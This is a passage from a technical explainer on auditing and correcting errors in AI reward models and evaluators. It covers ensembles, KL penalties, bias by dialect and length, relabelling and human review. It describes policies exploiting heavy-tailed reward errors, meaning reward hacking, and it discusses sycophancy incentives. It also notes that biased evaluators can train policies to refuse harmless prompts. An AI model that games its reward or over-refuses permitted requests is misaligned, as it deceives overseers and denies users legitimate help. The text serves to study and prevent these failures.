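The remaining difference shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so halving it takes about four times as many models. The theorem guarantees the best achievable true reward only if r̄ equals the true reward, which requires the models' errors to average zero on every response. If the procedure tends to produce reward models that overrate lists by 0.2, an infinite ensemble will also overrate lists by 0.2.

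The theorem assumes independent draws, bounded rewards, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the theorem experimentally. In their experiments, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the optimum, so the theorem describes the policy an ideal optimiser would reach.

### What the KL penalty can fix

The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives each response a probability proportional to

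π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reward model overrates a response by δ, the response's weight in this formula is exp(δ/β) times too large, so the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose 8% of the reference model's answers are lists, and the only difference in reward is that lists receive an extra 0.2. With that bias, a list would win just 55% of comparisons with an equally good answer that isn't a list.

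| β | Factor exp(0.2/β) | Share of lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 83% |

An answer that is truly better by 0.2 gets the same boost. The penalty affects improvements and errors alike, so a developer who strengthens it to suppress lists also loses some of the real gains. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from it. Coste and colleagues got better results, but their ensemble had already removed much of the error.

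Whether a KL penalty can contain an error also depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty lets true quality keep rising, provided quality has no upper limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to the reference model and performing no better than it.

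Suppose the reward model gives 10,000 to a worthless response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 attempts gains about 10 in average reward, while its KL divergence rises by only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues found that one open reward model's rewards looked light-tailed on text written by a Llama model. A smaller reward model's rewards also looked light-tailed, but they tested it only on random token sequences. A toxicity probability cannot produce this failure because it lies between 0 and 1, but its log-odds have no such limit. Light tails are also only half of the condition. The other half is that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

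A developer has good reason to use an ensemble when reward models disagree on a policy's responses. Members with different pretraining are worth the extra cost if the developer can afford them, and a conservative rule for combining their scores is worth testing against the mean when labels are noisy. A small KL penalty can then limit the members' remaining individual errors.

Neither an ensemble of reward models nor a KL penalty would correct a bias against a dialect that came from the labels. Five reward models trained on those labels would all tend to score the dialect lower, whatever their pretraining, so the bias would cause little disagreement between their scores. The weight of the KL penalty would determine only how far the policy moved away from the dialect.

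## Auditing and correcting the labels

A developer who suspects that an evaluator has biased the labels can check in five steps: measure the evaluator's errors against human labels, look for the same bias in the reward model, test whether scores follow features such as length, retrain on different labels, and test the resulting policy independently. The human labels come first because most of the later steps depend on them.

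### Error rates in each group

People label a sample of the current policy's responses without seeing the evaluator's scores. A simple random sample would contain few responses from small groups, so the developer divides the responses by group (such as dialect or language), topic and length, and samples from each division. The developer then compares how often the evaluator flags harmless responses and how often it misses faulty ones.

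Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses in standard English and 20% in a dialect. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

or about 200 harmless responses per group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Telling 10% from 15% would take about 680 per group.

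Measuring missed toxicity requires a larger sample. If 5% of responses are toxic, finding 200 toxic ones takes about 4,000 random responses per group. The developer can sample high-scoring responses more heavily and then weight each response by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample still needs some low-scoring responses, because they include the toxic ones the classifier missed.

A clear difference in rates between groups suggests systematic error. If the rates are high but similar everywhere, the errors may be mostly random, in which case more labels would help. Similar rates can also mean that the raters share the evaluator's bias, so the raters should include people who speak the dialect. In 20 comparisons at the 5% level, an average of one difference will look significant by chance, so surprising results should be checked on a second sample.

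The team should keep each person's rating as well as the majority label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on summaries of computer code, found that comparing judges with pooled labels often makes the judges seem as good as people or better when the raters disagree. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, separated controversial from uncontroversial preferences before measuring how well each annotation method agreed with people. An evaluator that disagrees with the majority on a controversial pair may not be wrong.

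### The same bias in the evaluator and the reward model

A matched-pair test measures one suspected bias directly. To test for bias against a dialect, for example, the developer rewrites standard English responses in that dialect without changing their meaning, then scores both versions with the evaluator and the reward model.

The rewriting needs its own checks. Mire and colleagues removed programming examples, because translating the keywords would have broken the code and lowered the scores for a reason unrelated to dialect. They used grammar rules that speakers had judged acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Speakers had also rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but much lower for naturalness.

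The evaluator and the reward model may use different scales, so the developer needs a common unit:

relative bias = average gap between matched versions / average gap between good and bad responses

The human sample identifies the good and bad responses. If the reward model scores standard English 0.6 higher than the dialect and good responses 2.0 higher than bad ones, its relative bias is 0.3. These are the likely explanations for some invented results:

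| Evaluator's relative bias | Reward model's relative bias | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The reward model learned the bias from the labels |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Hard labels or the starting model increased it |
| 0.3 | 0 | It mostly cancelled, because both responses in a pair used the same dialect |
| 0 | 0.3 | It came from the starting model or the choice of pairs |

*RewardBench 2* uses a similar comparison in its 102 "ties" questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues check whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the margin between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. By the same reasoning, a dialect gap larger than the gap between good and bad responses would be a serious fault.

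### Length, refusals and number of claims

An evaluator's scores may rise with length because longer answers are better, so a correlation alone doesn't establish a bias. With the human sample, the developer can fit

evaluator's score = a + b × human score + c × length

If c is near zero, the evaluator favours length only as much as people do. Noisy human ratings can make c look too large, because length then stands in for the part of quality that the ratings don't capture. Averaging several ratings per response reduces this problem.

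Removing the effect of length without first checking whether people also prefer longer text can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on summaries of 20 articles, where people shared the judge's preference for longer summaries. The correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. It helped on another dataset, where people did not share that preference.

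The developer should also measure the correlation separately for each prompt, since a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, four of the five models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

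The developer checks whether the evaluator often scores a refusal above a useful answer on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If it does, training on the labels will make the policy refuse too much. For a factuality scorer, the developer takes responses that people found equally accurate and checks whether the score changes with the number of claims. If the score rises as claims are added, it rewards padding, and if it falls, it rewards brevity.

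### Relabelling and retraining

To test whether the labels caused a bias in a reward model, a developer can relabel the same pairs with a different evaluator and train a second reward model from the same starting model with the same settings. Repeating both runs with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If the bias is absent from the second model, the original labels probably caused it. If it remains, it may come from the starting model, the choice of pairs, or an error both evaluators make.

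Shared errors can be strongly skewed in one direction. On the MNLI sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Relabelling these pairs with another judge from that panel would not have corrected them. The developer should therefore also have people relabel some of the pairs that involve the suspected feature.

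*From Constitutions to Control* shows how labels can change a policy in this way. It started with 400 preferences about which of two jobs to recommend to a named man or woman, and created versions with a growing share of them changed to match gender stereotypes. It trained five ordinary reward models on each version, used them to select responses, and fine-tuned policies on the selections. The more biased the labels were, the more often the policies recommended stereotypical jobs, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. A developer could run a small version of this experiment to check whether an audit can detect a bias of known size.

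### Testing the policy

The final check uses new responses from the trained policy and a measure not used in training, for the reasons given in the discussion of shared errors. It should cover more than the bias the developer tried to remove.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

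| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for spotting correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

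Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score from a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the test set includes every response's true quality. Their proof keeps the test set and both reward functions the same and changes only the model from which policy training starts. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but one starting model leads to a clean improvement, another to an improvement with a new bias, and two others to worse policies.

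Comparing the policies' own responses before and after the correction separates these outcomes if the developer can measure quality and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using starting models from two different families. Best-of-n selection can replace a full training run. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias.

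A high benchmark score cannot replace this test. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different model family, even if the reward model scores well on *RewardBench 2*.

### Recalibration and thresholds by group

When error rates differ between groups, the easiest correction is to recalibrate the scores for each group. In the earlier example, subtracting the 1 that the classifier had wrongly added to the log-odds of each dialect response would let both responses pass the 0.5 gate. A separate threshold for the dialect would produce the same pass or fail decisions but would not correct comparisons between a dialect response and a standard one.

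Both corrections require knowing which group each response belongs to. If a dialect detector recognises 80% of dialect responses, the other 20% keep the penalty. The estimates are also imprecise, since a false-alarm rate of 10% measured on 200 responses has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Neither correction helps where the evaluator barely separates good responses from bad ones, as with PolyGuard's scores for implicit hate in Arabic.

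A developer can also correct an estimate of how common a fault is without changing any labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's measured error rates. For a yes-or-no label,

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of toxic responses in each of two dialects, but has a false-alarm rate of 10% in the first and 20% in the second. If it flags 14% of responses in the first dialect and 23.5% in the second, the formula gives a true toxicity rate of 5% for both, so the difference in flag rates comes entirely from the classifier's false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds these error rates into the estimate, and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of response. Such methods correct averages, so a developer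 cannot use them to identify which individual labels to change.

### Ties in place of doubtful labels

A developer can replace doubtful labels with ties, either by widening the margin or by instructing the judge to ignore a misleading feature. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash increasingly strong instructions not to favour answers with citations. Without strong instructions, the worse answer won up to 50.5% of the time when it had the more impressive citations, and the strongest instructions reduced this to zero. But some instructions turned valid preferences into ties when one answer was moderately better. When the answers differed in correctness, accuracy stayed at 93% or higher, so a test limited to clear-cut cases would have missed these lost preferences.

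The developer then has to decide how to handle ties in training. A soft label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the two responses equally, which is right if they are equivalent but wrong if the evaluator couldn't determine which was better. Dropping the pair avoids that mistake but loses a training example. If one group's responses produce more ties, dropping them also leaves the reward model with less data about that group.

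### Counterexamples and adjusted weights

Adding pairs in which the rejected response contains the overrated feature can weaken a learned preference for it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, this correction worked for vagueness and jargon but not for lists. The added pairs cost little to generate, but they should match how often people reject the feature. The policy also needs testing for new biases afterwards, since removing one can strengthen another.

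Another approach is to build the reward from named behaviours, so that a developer can see and change the weight on each one. *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, then used the 89 that varied most in the experiments or that the researchers wanted to adjust. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored responses on these criteria and ranked the responses under the constitution. The researchers then fitted a linear model to find the weights that best explained each model's rankings.

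The positive weight on sycophancy described earlier appeared only in the fit to Gemma's rankings. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the constitution's instruction against sycophancy affected the evaluators differently.

To score sycophancy, the grader compared the original response with a new one written after removing the user's opinion from the prompt. This distinguishes flattery from deserved praise, because deserved praise should remain without the opinion. The researchers then reduced the reward further for sycophancy and for contradicting users just to seem independent. All three trained models became less likely to rate a text higher because the user liked it. This also held for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

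The researchers also refitted the reward so that desirable behaviours could not receive negative weights and undesirable ones could not receive positive weights. This constraint can reduce Gemma's incentive for sycophancy to zero, but pushing the policy away from sycophancy requires a separate penalty. Results with the constrained rewards were broadly similar to those with the unconstrained ones, and their rankings of responses to harmful requests agreed nearly as well with those of existing reward models. The constraint therefore appears to do little harm to the reward, but it works only for listed behaviours that developers can classify as good or bad.

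In the gender experiment, policies trained with the criteria-based reward hardly changed as the labels became more biased, with or without sign constraints. The criteria could show whether a response treated men and women differently, but not which gender it favoured, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype. The comparison with ordinary reward models was somewhat uneven, because those models learned from 400 biased pairs, while the criteria-based reward learned from 200 biased pairs and unbiased rankings from the other experiments.

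Grading required about 2.35 million separate scores for Gemma alone. The researchers trained each policy on the best responses from a fixed set, so they did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit the criteria during reinforcement learning.

### Sending selected items to people

People cannot check every label, so teams often have them check the pairs on which the evaluator is least confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted labels reach a chosen rate of agreement with the human majority.

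The developer has people label about 500 pairs, then starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, the developer calculates an upper confidence limit for how often the judge disagrees with people on pairs above the threshold. Suppose the target is 90% agreement and the confidence level is 90%. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 pairs, the limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If lowering the threshold adds pairs and the judge now disagrees on 21 of 260, the limit is about 10.7%, and the developer returns to the previous threshold. The observed disagreement is only 8.1%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%.

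The method depends on a useful measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues gave the judge five example preferences from each of five people, then averaged its predictions of what each person would choose. On one set of chatbot responses, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

The system started with a cheap judge and passed uncertain pairs to stronger ones. On summaries, it met a target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random data splits and labelled 55.7% of pairs. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its stated probability was at least 90% covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator and meets its targets more often on all four datasets tested.

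Jung and colleagues' system leaves the remaining pairs unlabelled, but a team could send them to people. With 100,000 summary pairs, about 44,000 would need human labels, costing at least $44,000 at Lambert's prices. The guarantee covers choices between two responses, but according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement as the number of candidates grows. That paper restores the guarantee by splitting the choice into two stages.

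The guarantee is an average over all accepted labels. If 5% of them involve a dialect and the judge is right on only 60% of those, it still reaches 90% overall if it is right on 92% of the rest. A biased evaluator may also be most confident where its bias is strongest, as Perspective was with "I saw his ass yesterday". People therefore need to check a random sample of confident labels in every group as well as the uncertain ones.

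*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs for human labelling by their expected value for training instead of by the judge's confidence. It trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixes of human and machine labels, then uses those predictions to choose the pairs. This targets the reward model's performance more directly, but the developer first has to collect both kinds of label on a shared set of pairs and train reward models on many different mixes.

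### How far a judge can replace human labels

A team might hope to shrink the human sample by combining it with a large number of judge labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save when the aim is to estimate how often a model's responses are good. The standard correction is

estimate = judge's average on many responses + average of (true label − judge's label) on the human sample

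The second term removes the judge's bias on average. But if the judge's labels are only weakly related to the true ones, this estimate can be less precise than the average of the human labels alone. A better version takes a weighted average of the two, with the weight chosen to make the result as precise as possible. With that weight and unlimited judge labels, the human sample becomes as informative as one that is larger by a factor of

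1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no labels and random samples. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model being judged gives a good response. The factor is therefore at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

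Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are safe and a classifier agrees with people 90% of the time. If it catches every unsafe response but raises as many false alarms as there are unsafe responses, it makes 1,000 human labels as informative as 1,800. If it misses 55% of the unsafe responses and flags 5% of the safe ones, its agreement is still 90%, but it makes the 1,000 labels only as informative as about 1,210.

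The condition for the limit is easy to meet when faults are rare. If 99% of a policy's responses are harmless, the limit applies unless a toxicity classifier agrees with people more than 99% of the time. Dorner and colleagues ran tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no labels, they found factors above 2 only when strong judges assessed a much weaker model, and many factors were well below 2.

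Larger savings are possible when checking a response is much easier than writing a good one, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit to 4. The theorem applies to measuring performance, so a developer cannot expect more machine labels to replace most of the human sample in an audit. It does not limit how much a reward model can learn from machine labels.

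### The labelling record

A labelling team should store a record with each dataset so that it can repeat the audit and trace later problems.

| Entry | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator version | Model version or saved weights, full prompt and policy text, settings, date and raw scores | Repeating the labels, and detecting unannounced changes like those to Perspective |
| Thresholds | Margins, gates, weights and calibration constants, with the data used to set them | Rebuilding the labels after recalibration |
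| Tie rate | Share of pairs tied or dropped, by group and topic | Finding groups about which the reward model has little evidence |
| Error by group | False-alarm and miss rates, number of responses behind each, and matched-pair results | Comparing evaluators and checking whether a correction worked |
| Human sample | The responses, how the team chose them, the instructions and each person's ratings | Testing a new evaluator on the same responses |

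The team should add an entry whenever it changes the evaluator or begins training a new policy. An evaluator's error rates can differ greatly from one model's responses to another's, so the team also needs a new human-labelled sample for each new policy.
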